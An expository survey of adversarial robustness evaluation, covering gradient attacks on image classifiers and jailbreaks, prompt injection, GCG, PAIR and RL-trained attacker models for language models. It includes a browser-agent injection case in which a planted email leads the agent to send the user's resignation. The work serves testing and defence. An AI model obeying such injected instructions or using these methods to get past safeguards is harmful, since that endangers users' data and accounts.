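# Automated and Hand-Crafted Adversarial Attacks in Robustness Evaluation

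## What attack generation is for, and how far it can be automated

An adversarial attack is an input, or a procedure for producing inputs, meant to make an AI system fail in a specified way. Evaluators attack AI systems to learn how robust they are, meaning how well they hold up against someone trying to make them fail. The target is the system under attack, together with any filters around it. People can design the attacks themselves or leave part of the work to a search algorithm or another AI model.

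Random testing is a poor way to find rare failures. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) calculate in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a million random tests have just under a 0.1 per cent chance of catching a system that fails one time in a billion, so random testing cannot in practice distinguish that system from one that never fails. An attacker searches for failures deliberately, so attacking a system gives an estimate of its worst case. This is the case that matters for a spam filter or a malware detector, where somebody profits from each mistake.

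### Adversarial examples, jailbreaks and prompt injections

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine learning system err. For example, an image classifier correctly labels a photograph of a cat. An attacker then changes the brightness of many pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice, and the classifier labels the altered photograph "toaster". Researchers usually write the limit on such changes as $\mathcal{D}(x, x') \leq \epsilon$, where $x$ is the original image, $x'$ is the altered one and $\mathcal{D}$ measures the distance between them. If $\mathcal{D}$ is the largest change to any single pixel value and $\epsilon$ is 8/255, a common setting, no value may change by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

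A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce output that its developer trained or configured it to refuse. For example, a publisher might tell its chatbot never to reveal the ending of a detective novel, and a reader might word a question so that the chatbot names the murderer. A prompt injection is an instruction that someone places in material a model reads, in order to divert the model from its user's or developer's task. If a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page, a line on the page telling AI systems to reply only with "Hacked" might make the assistant do that instead. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks, in which the user works against the model's designer, from prompt injections, in which an outsider works against the user, usually putting the user's private data, files and accounts at risk.

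Whether an input counts as a successful attack depends on the threat model, which defines success and limits the attacker's knowledge, resources and permitted changes. Carlini and colleagues divide the threat model into goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be any wrong answer or a particular one. A malware detector's owner, for example, cares about malicious programs that pass as harmless but may not care about harmless programs flagged as malicious. Capabilities also depend on the task. An attacker can rewrite a malicious program heavily as long as it still does its damage, whereas an altered image has to stay recognisable. The test is meaningful only if the changes are sufficiently limited. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and each can change by up to $\epsilon = 0.5$, an attacker can turn every image into the same grey square, and no classifier can do better than guess.

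Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of attacker knowledge. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would alter the output. One kind of black-box attacker sees only the outputs and the scores or probabilities behind them. The most restricted kind sees only the final text or label. A threat model may also set a query budget, the number of inputs the attacker may send. Nasr and colleagues deliberately allow the attacker generous computing power because, they argue, a defence that can be broken by a cluster of graphics processors running for 24 hours offers no real security.

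### Why a failed attack proves so little

An attack that produces an input inside the threat model and makes the target fail shows that the target has that weakness, however the attacker found it. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) explains that when an attack fails, either there was no weakness to find or the attack was too weak to find it. The evaluator sees the same result in both cases. Marijan and Gotlieb (2022), in *Software Testing for Machine Learning*, compare this to ordinary software, where a test run that finds no bugs does not show that there are none.

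Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. They also warn that attacks very often fail only because the person running them has made a correctable mistake. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* develops a partial remedy, which is to plant an adversarial example inside the permitted region and check whether the attack finds it. An attack that misses the planted example is too weak to count as evidence, but finding it is only a minimum check, since the attack could still miss others.

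The same asymmetry appears in robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a classifier still gets right when an attacker targets each one within the threat model. For example, a classifier might label 90 of 100 images correctly when there is no attack. Attack A breaks 30 of those 90, meaning it finds a permitted change to each of the 30 that makes the classifier mislabel it. Attack B breaks 25, including 15 that A also breaks.

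Attack A alone leaves 60 images correct and B alone leaves 65, so an evaluator with only one of them would report a robust accuracy of 60 or 65 per cent. An evaluator with both should count an image as broken if either attack broke it. That makes 30 + 25 − 15 = 40 broken images, which leaves 90 − 40 = 50 correct and a robust accuracy of 50 per cent.

The joint figure depends on how much the two attacks overlap. It would have been 35 per cent if they had broken entirely different images, and it would have stayed at 60 if all 25 of B's images had been among A's 30. A second attack is therefore worth adding for the images it breaks that the first one missed, and its solo score is a poor guide to how many of those there are.

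In general, let $f$ be the classifier, let $x_1, \dots, x_N$ be the test images with correct labels $y_1, \dots, y_N$, and let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of attacks that the evaluator tried, where attack $a$ turns $x_i$ into $a(x_i)$. Measured robust accuracy is the share of images that survive everything:

$$R_{\mathcal{A}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i) = y_i \ \text{ and } \ f(a(x_i)) = y_i \ \text{ for every } a \in \mathcal{A}\big]$$

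The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 when it fails. True robust accuracy $R$ has the same form with a harsher condition: the classifier must answer correctly on every permitted version of $x_i$, including all those that no attack produced. An image that passes the harsher condition automatically passes the milder one, so

$$R \leq R_{\mathcal{A}}.$$

Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy for those images. Adding an attack to $\mathcal{A}$ either lowers the measurement or leaves it unchanged. Testing on 10,000 images instead of 100 reduces the measurement's variance but not its upward bias. The inequality assumes that the attacks stayed within the threat model and that the labels still hold for the altered images, which is why the permitted changes have to be small.

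The overstatement can be large. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) reports two attacks on the same handwritten-digit classifier that give upper bounds on robust accuracy more than 22 percentage points apart. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a wider gap when they ran four attacks on a defended classifier of small photographs. Without an attack, it classified 79.28 per cent of images correctly. One attack left that figure unchanged, which by itself would have suggested that the classifier was perfectly robust. The others lowered it to 39.99, 32.34 and 20.44 per cent. It fell to 18.50 per cent when an image counted as correct only if it withstood all four attacks. The paper that proposed the defence had reported 52.4 per cent.

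Only a mathematical proof can establish a lower bound on a model's robust accuracy. For one digit classifier, Croce and Hein cite a proof that robust accuracy is at least 93.32 per cent, and accuracy under their attacks was 93.96 per cent, so the true figure lies between the two. Few models allow such a proof. Carlini and colleagues note that verifying even modestly sized networks is often computationally intractable, and that the proofs cover only the specific examples checked. For other models, the evaluator's confidence depends on how strong the failed attacks were. The main purpose of attack generation in a robustness evaluation is therefore to produce attacks strong enough that their failure is evidence of robustness.

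With language models the usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts, or of goals, on which an attack succeeds. An attacker who gets ten tries at each of 100 goals, and succeeds exactly once on 50 of them, has an ASR of 5 per cent per attempt but 50 per cent per goal. The per-goal rate measured with the attacks tried is a lower bound on what the best permitted attacker could achieve, whereas the bound for images is an upper one. It is also less reliable than the bound for images, because it depends on a judge, the person, rule or model that decides whether each attempt succeeded, and a lenient judge can count failed attempts as successes. Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand for that reason. Because the best permitted attacker can do at least as well as any attack tried, they do not count a defence as robust if it fails against even one adaptive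 attack (an attack altered, by a person or automatically, to suit that defence or the target's replies), however well it did against the rest.

### Who decides what

Strong attacks take skill and time, which are both scarce, so there is interest in automating them. The usual terms for describing this automation are not very helpful. Red teaming is the organised attempt to make a system fail so that its owners can find and fix the weaknesses. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) sorts it into manual, automated and mixed methods. People write the prompts in manual red teaming, while AI models or templates produce them in automated red teaming, sometimes with a classifier to grade the results.

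OpenAI's account of testing DALL-E 3, an image generator, shows how much the middle category, which mixes manual and automated work, has to cover. Human testers probed the system freely and found gaps. OpenAI then had the language model GPT-4 write more prompts based on theirs, and used a GPT-4 classifier to check whether the system had refused or adequately rewritten each request.

In image research, "automated" can also refer to either how an attack runs or how it was built. Croce and Hein's four-attack ensemble, AutoAttack, runs without manual tuning, but *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes its construction as manual because people selected the component attacks.

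It is more useful to ask who chooses the strategy, who writes the individual attack, who adapts it to the target, and who judges success. Four common methods differ on these points.

| Method | Chooses the strategy | Writes the individual attack | Adapts it to the target | Judges success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt list | People | People, sometimes with a model adding variants | Nobody | A person, a rule or a model |
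| Gradient attack | People, who design the algorithm | The algorithm | The algorithm, using the target's gradients; people rework it for an unusual defence | A rule, such as "the label is wrong" |
| Attacker model | The model, towards a goal it receives | The model | The model, using the target's replies | Usually another model or a rule |
| Code-writing agent | The agent, which designs the algorithm | The algorithm | The algorithm during a run; the agent between runs | A scoring program that people wrote |

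A fixed prompt list is a static attack set, which evaluators run unchanged against every target. A gradient attack automatically produces a new input for each image, but it still counts here as hand-crafted because people designed the strategy and wrote the program that carries it out. Nasr and colleagues describe this as the standard way to break image defences.

In a model-driven attack, a learned model chooses the strategy or writes the content. The simplest kind uses an attacker model, a language model prompted or trained to produce attacks on a target. OpenAI describes one such model, GPT-Red, as sending a prompt, observing the reply and trying again. *Claudini* (2026) distinguishes attacker models from code-writing agents, which write an algorithm that then searches for attacks. The agent does the job a human designer does in a gradient attack, and the resulting attacks may look much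 the same.

Models can even choose the goals of an attack. In one line of research that OpenAI describes, one model brainstorms goals an attacker might have, a second learns to attack the target in pursuit of them, and moderation models and rules supply the reward. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) presents a system in which the operator states an objective in ordinary language and an agent assembles the attacks and the scoring. It seems that any one of the four decisions can be made without a person, at least for some targets. In all these arrangements, people still set the threat model and the budget, and have some say in what counts as a failure worth finding. Mistakes in these choices are serious because an automated attacker pursues whatever the scoring rewards, including attacks that are scored as successes but don't actually work.

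Methods that divide the decisions differently tend to differ in five properties. Scale is how many attacks an evaluator can run with a given amount of time and money. Adaptivity is how far the attack changes in response to the particular defence or the target's replies. Interpretability is whether a person can tell from a successful attack why it worked, and so what to repair; a short string of apparently random characters can defeat a model without giving any sign of why. Control covers whether the attack stays inside the threat model and targets the failure the evaluator intended, and who can use it afterwards. Reproducibility is whether another team, following the same procedure on the same target, would get the same result. These properties sometimes conflict. Anyone can rerun a fixed prompt list, which cannot adapt, while an attacker model that responds to every reply may never repeat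 the same sequence of prompts.

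## Attacks designed by experts

### Projected gradient descent

Croce and Hein described projected gradient descent (PGD) in 2020 as the most popular way to test the robustness of image classifiers. It works like training with the roles swapped. When developers train a classifier, they adjust its parameters to lower a loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. An attacker using PGD leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the image to raise the loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step as

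$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $x^{t}$ is the image after $t$ steps, $y$ is the correct label and $\theta$ is the set of classifier parameters. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows, for each pixel value, whether raising it would raise the loss. The function $\mathrm{sgn}$ keeps only the sign of each entry, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The projection $\Pi$ moves any value that has left the permitted region $x+\mathcal{S}$ back to the edge.

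Suppose one pixel value is 100 on a scale of 0 to 255 and the limit on changes is 8, so it may end anywhere from 92 to 108. The attack starts it at a random permitted value, say 103. If the step size is 2 and the gradient stays positive, the value goes to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. The attack updates all the other pixel values in the same way at the same time. After a set number of steps, the attacker checks whether the label has changed. If it hasn't, the attacker can restart from another random point.

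All of this runs without supervision, but a person has to choose the loss, the step size, the number of steps, the number of restarts and the perturbation limit. Mądry and colleagues' results on a classifier of handwritten digits show how much the number of steps and restarts matters. The classifier had been trained on adversarial examples, a method called adversarial training, and got 98.8 per cent of unaltered digits right. An attack with a single large step lowered its accuracy to 95.6 per cent. One run of 40 small steps lowered it to 93.2 per cent, one run of 100 steps to 91.8 per cent, and 20 restarts of 100 steps each to 89.3 per cent. An evaluator who stopped after one run of 40 steps would have overstated the classifier's robust accuracy by at least 3.9 percentage points.

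More iterations do not help much if the step size is wrong. Croce and Hein found that with a fixed step size, the loss usually levels off after a few iterations, so the number of iterations is a misleading guide to an attack's strength.

Attackers have to choose a loss because their real aim, a wrong label, gives no gradient to follow. The label stays the same until the image crosses a boundary, then changes abruptly. Attackers therefore use a substitute that changes smoothly, most often the cross-entropy $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label. As $p_y$ falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the cross-entropy rises from 0.11 to 2.30. A poor substitute can make the attack fail. On one defended classifier in Croce and Hein's tests, a gradient attack using cross-entropy left accuracy at 89.48 per cent, while versions using a different loss left it at 0.49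 per cent or less.

The perturbation limit is part of the threat model, so changing it changes what the result means. The other four choices affect only how close the attack comes to the worst case.

Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than a well-run PGD attack. They had started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. The conjecture was badly wrong for many other defences, but it has held up fairly well for their own classifiers. Croce and Hein's stronger attack later lowered the reported robust accuracy of those classifiers by 3.00 percentage points on small photographs and 1.12 on digits.

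### Gradient masking, and attacks as experiments

PGD uses a model's gradients to search for inputs that the model gets wrong. A defence masks its gradients if it makes them useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. PGD then fails to find those examples, and the defence looks more robust than it is.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine papers accepted that year at the machine learning conference ICLR, all claiming robustness against white-box attackers without a formal proof. They concluded that seven relied on masked gradients, and they broke six of those completely and one partially, staying within each paper's own threat model. The defences masked gradients in three ways. Some contained a step with no usable derivative, such as rounding, which "shattered" the gradient. Others behaved randomly,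 so a gradient computed on one run was wrong for the next. A third group passed the image through so many repeated computations that the gradient shrank towards zero or became extremely large.

They also listed five warning signs, each of which is a result that should not occur if the attack is working properly:

- An attack that takes one step beats an attack that takes many.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box attack, which has strictly more information.
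- An attack with no limit on the size of its changes still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- A larger perturbation limit does not raise the success rate.

Thermometer encoding, one of the seven defences, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, like the level in a thermometer. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the value to 0.67 leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero, and the row changes only when the value crosses 0.7. The designers believed that making the network respond less linearly to its input would remove adversarial examples. Combined with adversarial training, the defence scored 80 per cent against the designers' own white-box attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes.

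Athalye and colleagues noticed that the designers' own black-box test had reduced accuracy to 67 per cent. An attack that used less knowledge of the model had reduced accuracy further, which is the second warning sign. They suspected that the encoding was hiding the gradient and contributing little or nothing else. To test this, they left the defended classifier unchanged when it processed an image and substituted a smooth approximation of the encoding only when computing the gradient. They call this technique Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA).

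An attack using a better gradient cut the accuracy of the combined defence, which used both the encoding and adversarial training, from 80 to 30 per cent. This was well below what adversarial training achieved without the encoding. For the version without adversarial training, accuracy fell from 50 per cent to zero. These results showed that the encoding had not really removed adversarial examples. It had made the combined defence worse because the classifier had trained only against a weak attack.

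The designers could not have learned any of this from a success rate alone. The expert attack changed only the attacker's access to a gradient, so it identified which part of the defence accounted for the apparent robustness. For the random defences, the corresponding change was to average the gradient over many random draws. One such defence resized and padded each image at random, and its designers had dismissed an attack over a larger range of random choices as computationally impossible. Averaging over the randomness cut the defence's accuracy from 32.8 per cent to zero.

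A defence can also withstand such a test. Athalye and colleagues examined Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, saw no sign of masking and could not reduce the claimed robustness. Their results for Defense-GAN were mixed. This defence uses an image-generating network to replace each input with the nearest image the network can produce, on the theory that adversarial images lie outside the network's range. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial images within that range, which refuted the theory. But their attack on the real system succeeded only 45 per cent of the time, because the system carried out the replacement imperfectly.

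Other researchers then began to treat any defence that showed none of the five signs as free of gradient masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that the signs do not cover every case, so their absence does not rule out masking, particularly in defences that add random noise. Athalye and colleagues had already said that the list was incomplete when they published it. I think a clean checklist rules out only the most common mistakes.

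Researchers still use the checklist. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) propose a classifier built from simulated oscillators that start in random states and influence one another. They report 76.63 per cent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training. Because the classifier is random, they average each gradient over 20 draws. They also run a black-box attack and attacks transferred from another network, and vary the number of PGD steps from 10 to 100. These are sensible checks for known kinds of masking, but the defence's proposers ran them all. The paper includes no test by an outsider with a theory about why the defence might only appear to work, as Athalye and colleagues provided for earlier defences.

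### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein noticed that even papers trying to follow published guidelines often got the evaluation wrong, and they blamed the lack of a protocol that worked without tuning. Their answer was AutoAttack, which fixes every setting in advance and runs four attacks:

- APGD-CE is an improved PGD that uses cross-entropy and accepts any wrong label.
- Targeted APGD-DLR is the same algorithm with a new loss. It aims in turn at the nine wrong labels that the classifier finds most plausible.
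- Targeted FAB looks for the smallest change that produces a mistake, also trying nine labels.
- Square Attack changes the image by random search and sees only the classifier's scores, so masked gradients do not affect it. It gets 5,000 queries.

The three gradient-based attacks take 100 iterations per run. APGD (Auto-PGD) adjusts its step size automatically. It starts with a step of twice the perturbation limit, which lets it search widely within the permitted region, and checks its progress after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 iterations. At each check, it halves the step size if fewer than 75 per cent of the steps since the previous check raised the loss. It also halves the step size if the previous check left it unchanged and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, it resumes from the best image found so far.

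The new loss deals with a weakness of cross-entropy. Suppose a classifier gives three labels scores of 10, 8 and 5, and the first is correct. It converts these into probabilities, and the correct label gets about 0.88. If someone multiplies all the scores by 100, the classifier chooses the same label for every image as before, but the probability of the correct label is now so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. The difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss avoids this:

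$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{z_{\text{wrong}} - z_{\text{correct}}}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

The $z$ values are the classifier's scores, or logits. The numerator is the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the correct one. In the denominator, $z_{(1)}$ is the highest score and $z_{(3)}$ the third highest. In the example the loss is $(8-10)/(10-5) = -0.4$, and multiplying every score by 100 does not change it. The loss is positive only when the classifier predicts the wrong label. On one defended classifier with 81.30 per cent accuracy on unaltered images, accuracy under APGD was 79.67 per cent with cross-entropy and 41.16 per cent with the targeted form of DLR.

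Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic classifiers from published papers. It found lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported in all but one case, and the gap was more than 10 points in 13 cases. In the remaining case, it came within 0.03 points of the reported result, which had taken 180 restarts. For nine randomised classifiers, they had to modify the procedure by averaging over random draws and leaving out FAB, and robust accuracy was again lower than reported for all nine.

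Croce and Hein chose AutoAttack's four attacks, identified the problem with cross-entropy, wrote the loss that fixes it and set the 75 per cent rule. The program carries out those decisions and cannot generate new hypotheses about an unfamiliar defence. Croce and Hein recommended it as a minimal test and did not claim that it was the ultimate attack.

AutoAttack became the standard test through RobustBench, a public leaderboard of image classifiers. According to *RobustBench* (2020), the leaderboard restricts which models it admits, and AutoAttack warns the user when a model breaks the restrictions. The paper also acknowledges that AutoAttack may overestimate the robustness of some models that meet them. The leaderboard therefore has a separate column for the lowest accuracy from any known evaluation.

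*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that the default perturbation limit of 8/255 is unrealistically high, because simple detectors catch nearly all the images that AutoAttack produces with it. This argument is reasonable for attackers who do not know that a detector is present. But AutoAttack's default version is not designed to evade detectors, so the result is weak evidence about attackers who try to evade them.

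### Hand-designed attacks on language models

Experts attack language models in two main ways. They write or collect prompts, and they design algorithms that search for prompts.

A curated jailbreak collection usually combines a list of outputs that the model ought to refuse to produce with prompts designed to elicit them. The curators decide which failures matter, remove duplicates and often label each prompt by strategy. If one kind of prompt succeeds far more often than the rest, developers have some idea of what to repair. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes several such resources. JailbreakBench has 100 behaviours to test and a store of submitted attacks. HarmBench standardises the comparison of 18 attack methods on 33 models, so it is as much a collection of methods as of prompts. AgentDojo is a similar resource for prompt injection, with 97 tasks for an AI agent and 629 test cases.

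Collections of attack prompts are easy to run and inspect, but they contain only what their curators thought of or found. If developers train a model against a public collection, a low success rate may mean only that the model has learned to refuse those prompts.

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, takes the second approach. It adds a string of tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads, to the end of a request. The designers had to find a smooth stand-in for "the model complies", much as the designers of PGD needed one for "the label is wrong". They chose the probability that the reply opens with a particular affirmative phrase. If $x$ is the request, $s$ is the added string of $m$ tokens from a vocabulary $V$, and $y^{*}_1, \dots, y^{*}_H$ are the tokens of the phrase, the objective is

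$$\min_{s \in V^{m}} \; -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p\big(y^{*}_i \mid x, s, y^{*}_1, \dots, y^{*}_{i-1}\big)$$

If a three-token phrase has successive probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the model produces the whole phrase with probability 0.36, and the loss is 1.02. Raising that probability lowers the loss. The search has to choose among whole tokens and can't make small adjustments as it could with pixel values. With a vocabulary of 30,000, there are about $3.5 \times 10^{89}$ possible 20-token strings.

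GCG generates its attack string automatically, but it counts as hand-crafted because people supplied its central idea, that a model which starts to agree will probably go on to comply. However, a model may open with the agreeing phrase that GCG targets and then refuse, or comply without using that phrase, so evaluators still need a judge for the full reply.

Zou and colleagues measured their success rates on models from 2023, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest, but the choice of objective still matters. Talluri cites later work by Geisler and colleagues, who replaced the fixed phrase with an objective based on the distribution of the model's replies. This doubled the success rate on Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta, and raised it from 2 to 50 per cent against a defended model. As with cross-entropy and DLR, a person had to recognise that the old objective was limiting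 the search.

### What expert design costs

The first drawback of attacks designed by experts is the labour they require. Athalye and colleagues worked through nine defences one at a time and wrote their own implementations, partly because complete source code had been released for only four of them. Diagnosing each defence took knowledge that did not automatically transfer to the next. AutoAttack covered far more classifiers because it involved no diagnosis.

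Expert attacks also miss whatever the experts have not thought of. The designers of the random-resizing defence had considered a stronger attack and wrongly ruled it out. Talluri describes work by Guo and colleagues on "imbalanced gradients", in which one part of the loss overwhelms another and pushes the attack in a poor direction. This is not one of the three mechanisms that Athalye and colleagues described, and an attack built around it beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences.

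Fixed settings cause a related problem with unusual defences. On one RobustBench leaderboard, a classifier scores 42.67 per cent under AutoAttack. Adding MeanSparse, an operation that sparsifies the network's internal features, appears to raise this to 44.78. But when evaluators ran APGD with BPDA, which substitutes a smooth approximation for the new operation, the score fell to 42.25, slightly below that of the original classifier. Another MeanSparse model, on the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10, shows the same pattern, falling from 72.08 to 68.94 per cent. In both cases, someone had to recognise that the defence required BPDA, a technique that Athalye and colleagues had published in 2018.

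### Auto-ART and the automated checklist

Talluri's Auto-ART is a recent attempt to automate that kind of recognition. It offers more than 50 attacks and screens each classifier before running the ones that need the most computation. One screening measure, the Robustness Diagnostic Index (RDI), compares the distance between classes in the network's internal representation with the spread within each class. Another, FOSC, is the average size of the loss gradient, and Auto-ART treats a value above 0.1 as a sign of gradient masking. The software can combine FOSC with two other signals, including a gap between white-box and black-box results.

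The idea is reasonable, since several of the warning signs are easy to compute, but the evidence for this version is weak. Talluri, an independent researcher working alone, tested it on ten CIFAR-10 classifiers. It detected 92 per cent of known masking cases, but there were only 12, and Talluri chose the FOSC threshold to reach at least 92 per cent on them. It could perform much worse on new defences.

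The FOSC threshold also seems to miss one common kind of gradient masking, in which almost all gradients are zero, as in Croce and Hein's cross-entropy example. Such a classifier would have a very low FOSC and pass the check, although the other signals might catch it. FOSC also flags the classifier Wong2020Fast, which Croce and Hein had already tested. Their gradient attacks left it with 43.22 to 45.90 per cent accuracy, and the black-box Square Attack left it with 53.32 per cent. Gradient attacks are expected to lower accuracy more than black-box attacks when gradients are informative, so the flag looks like a false alarm.

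Several of the paper's numbers are inconsistent. In the abstract, 23.5 points is the gap between average and worst-case robustness across different ways of measuring the size of a change. In the body, it is the drop from the usual single measure to the worst case, and the gap between average and worst case is 11.2 points. The paper claims that RDI is 30 times faster than AutoAttack, based on AutoAttack taking about 360 seconds, but a later table gives 5,420 seconds for the largest network, which would make RDI about 460 times faster. The paper also attributes 71.07 per cent robust accuracy to a model it labels Pang2022, while RobustBench lists that figure for a different network, RaWideResNet-70-16.

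RDI ranks the ten classifiers in nearly the same order as AutoAttack, so it may be useful for deciding which models to test first. But this agreement is little help with a defence for which AutoAttack gives the wrong result. Talluri acknowledges that FOSC is less informative when a classifier contains steps with no derivative, for which Athalye and colleagues had to work out a substitute by hand.

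## Language models that write and refine attacks

When a gradient attack fails for an unfamiliar reason, a person has to work out why and redesign it. A language model can do some of this work when the attack consists of ordinary text, because it can read the target's reply and try another approach. Most attacker models work in a loop:

1. The attacker model receives a goal, such as getting a publisher's chatbot to reveal the ending of a detective novel.
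2. It writes a prompt meant to achieve the goal.
3. The target replies.
4. A judge scores the reply.
5. The attacker model reads the reply and the score, then writes a new prompt.

Suppose the chatbot refuses to name the murderer but discusses the first ten chapters. The attacker model's next prompt might be "Which characters from those chapters appear in the sequel?" The loop stops when the judge reports a success or the query budget runs out.

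The idea of using one language model to test another predates ChatGPT. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used language models to generate inputs and found some that made a target model produce harmful text. They presented the method as one of many tools that developers would need. In its simplest form, a model writes many test questions, and the evaluator keeps the ones that draw a harmful reply.

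"Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries" (Chao et al., 2023) added the revision step with Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), a black-box attack in which the attacker model rewrites its prompt after each reply. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), which followed soon after, develops several drafts at once and drops the unpromising ones. Both are now standard in attack libraries.

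Refining an attack is useful only if it works better than making repeated independent attempts. If each independent attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, 100 attempts have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one success. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) gave the same attacker model a fixed number of queries and had it either make independent attempts or see the result of each attempt before making the next. The share of tasks with at least one success was higher when the model could see the results, and the advantage was clearest with large numbers of queries, so the target's replies evidently contained information that the attacker model could use.

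### Training an attacker with reinforcement learning

PAIR's attacker model learns only within a single attempt at a goal. Its parameters stay the same, so nothing it learns carries over to the next goal. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, changes the parameters to make rewarded behaviour more probable.

Let $c$ be what the attacker model observes, such as the goal and the text around the place where its attack will go. Let $\pi_\phi(a \mid c)$ be the probability that it writes attack $a$ when its parameters are $\phi$, and let $\pi_0$ be the same model before training. The reward $R(c,a)$ is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails. A common objective is

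$$\max_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{c,\;a \sim \pi_\phi(\cdot \mid c)}\left[\, R(c,a) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(a \mid c)}{\pi_0(a \mid c)} \,\right]$$

The second term penalizes drift from the starting model. Its average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models, and $\beta$ sets its weight. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and training has raised the probability of a particular successful attack from 0.0001 to 0.02. The ratio is 200, its logarithm is about 5.3, and the reward is 1 − 0.53 = 0.47. If training had left the probability unchanged, the reward would be 1.

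Without the penalty, the attacker model can maximise its reward by repeating one attack that works, or by producing strange text that the judge wrongly scores as a success. The penalty makes both more expensive. The best possible attacker under this objective has a simple form:

$$\pi^{*}(a \mid c) \;\propto\; \pi_0(a \mid c)\, e^{R(c,a)/\beta}$$

If the starting model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and the penalty weight $\beta$ is 0.1, the odds of success rise by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and the trained model succeeds about 96 per cent of the time. With $\beta$ at 1, it succeeds less than 0.3 per cent of the time, so training has little effect. In both cases, the successful attacks keep their relative frequencies from the starting model. The penalty therefore preserves existing variety, but a strategy that the starting model almost never used stays rare among the successes.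 Real training only approximates this optimum. Some researchers also reward diversity directly.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker trained by reinforcement learning to find prompt injections against a browser agent, an AI system that reads web pages and clicks on things for its user. The attacker sends a candidate injection to a simulator, which runs the agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker can revise and rerun the attack several times before finalizing it.

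OpenAI chose reinforcement learning partly because such attacks may succeed only after many steps, with no useful signal along the way. In its demonstration, the attacker places an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent finds the email and sends the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI reports that the attacker could direct workflows of tens or even hundreds of steps, and that some of its strategies had not appeared in OpenAI's human red teaming or in outside reports. The post gives no success rates.

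OpenAI's attacker can see the agent's private reasoning, which outside attackers cannot. This helps a developer find weaknesses before outsiders do, but the attacker's success rate, if OpenAI published one, would not show how easily an outsider could succeed.

### Recombining attacks that people collected

Another approach improves the attacker model's instructions without changing its parameters. WildTeaming (2024) draws on a public collection of harmful requests and jailbreak tactics gathered from the internet. It selects a request and some tactics at random, then prompts an attacker model to combine them. The resulting prompts are varied, but the method does not adjust its selections based on which combinations work.

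*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues at Capital One, 2026) adds that learning. It uses 50,500 requests and 13,311 tactics from the WildTeaming collection. One request and one tactic can be paired in about 672 million ways, and adding a second tactic raises the number into the trillions, so an evaluator can try only a tiny fraction of the combinations.

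The program chooses among combinations of requests and tactics with a contextual bandit, an algorithm that repeatedly picks from options with unknown rewards, using a description of each option. In each trial, it draws 500 random combinations. It represents each request and tactic by ten numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings. A small neural network, with only 2,201 weights in the single-tactic version, estimates how likely each combination is to succeed and how uncertain that estimate is. The program picks one combination, the attacker model writes the prompt, the target replies and a judge model scores the result. The network then updates its estimates, including those for similar combinations it has never tried.

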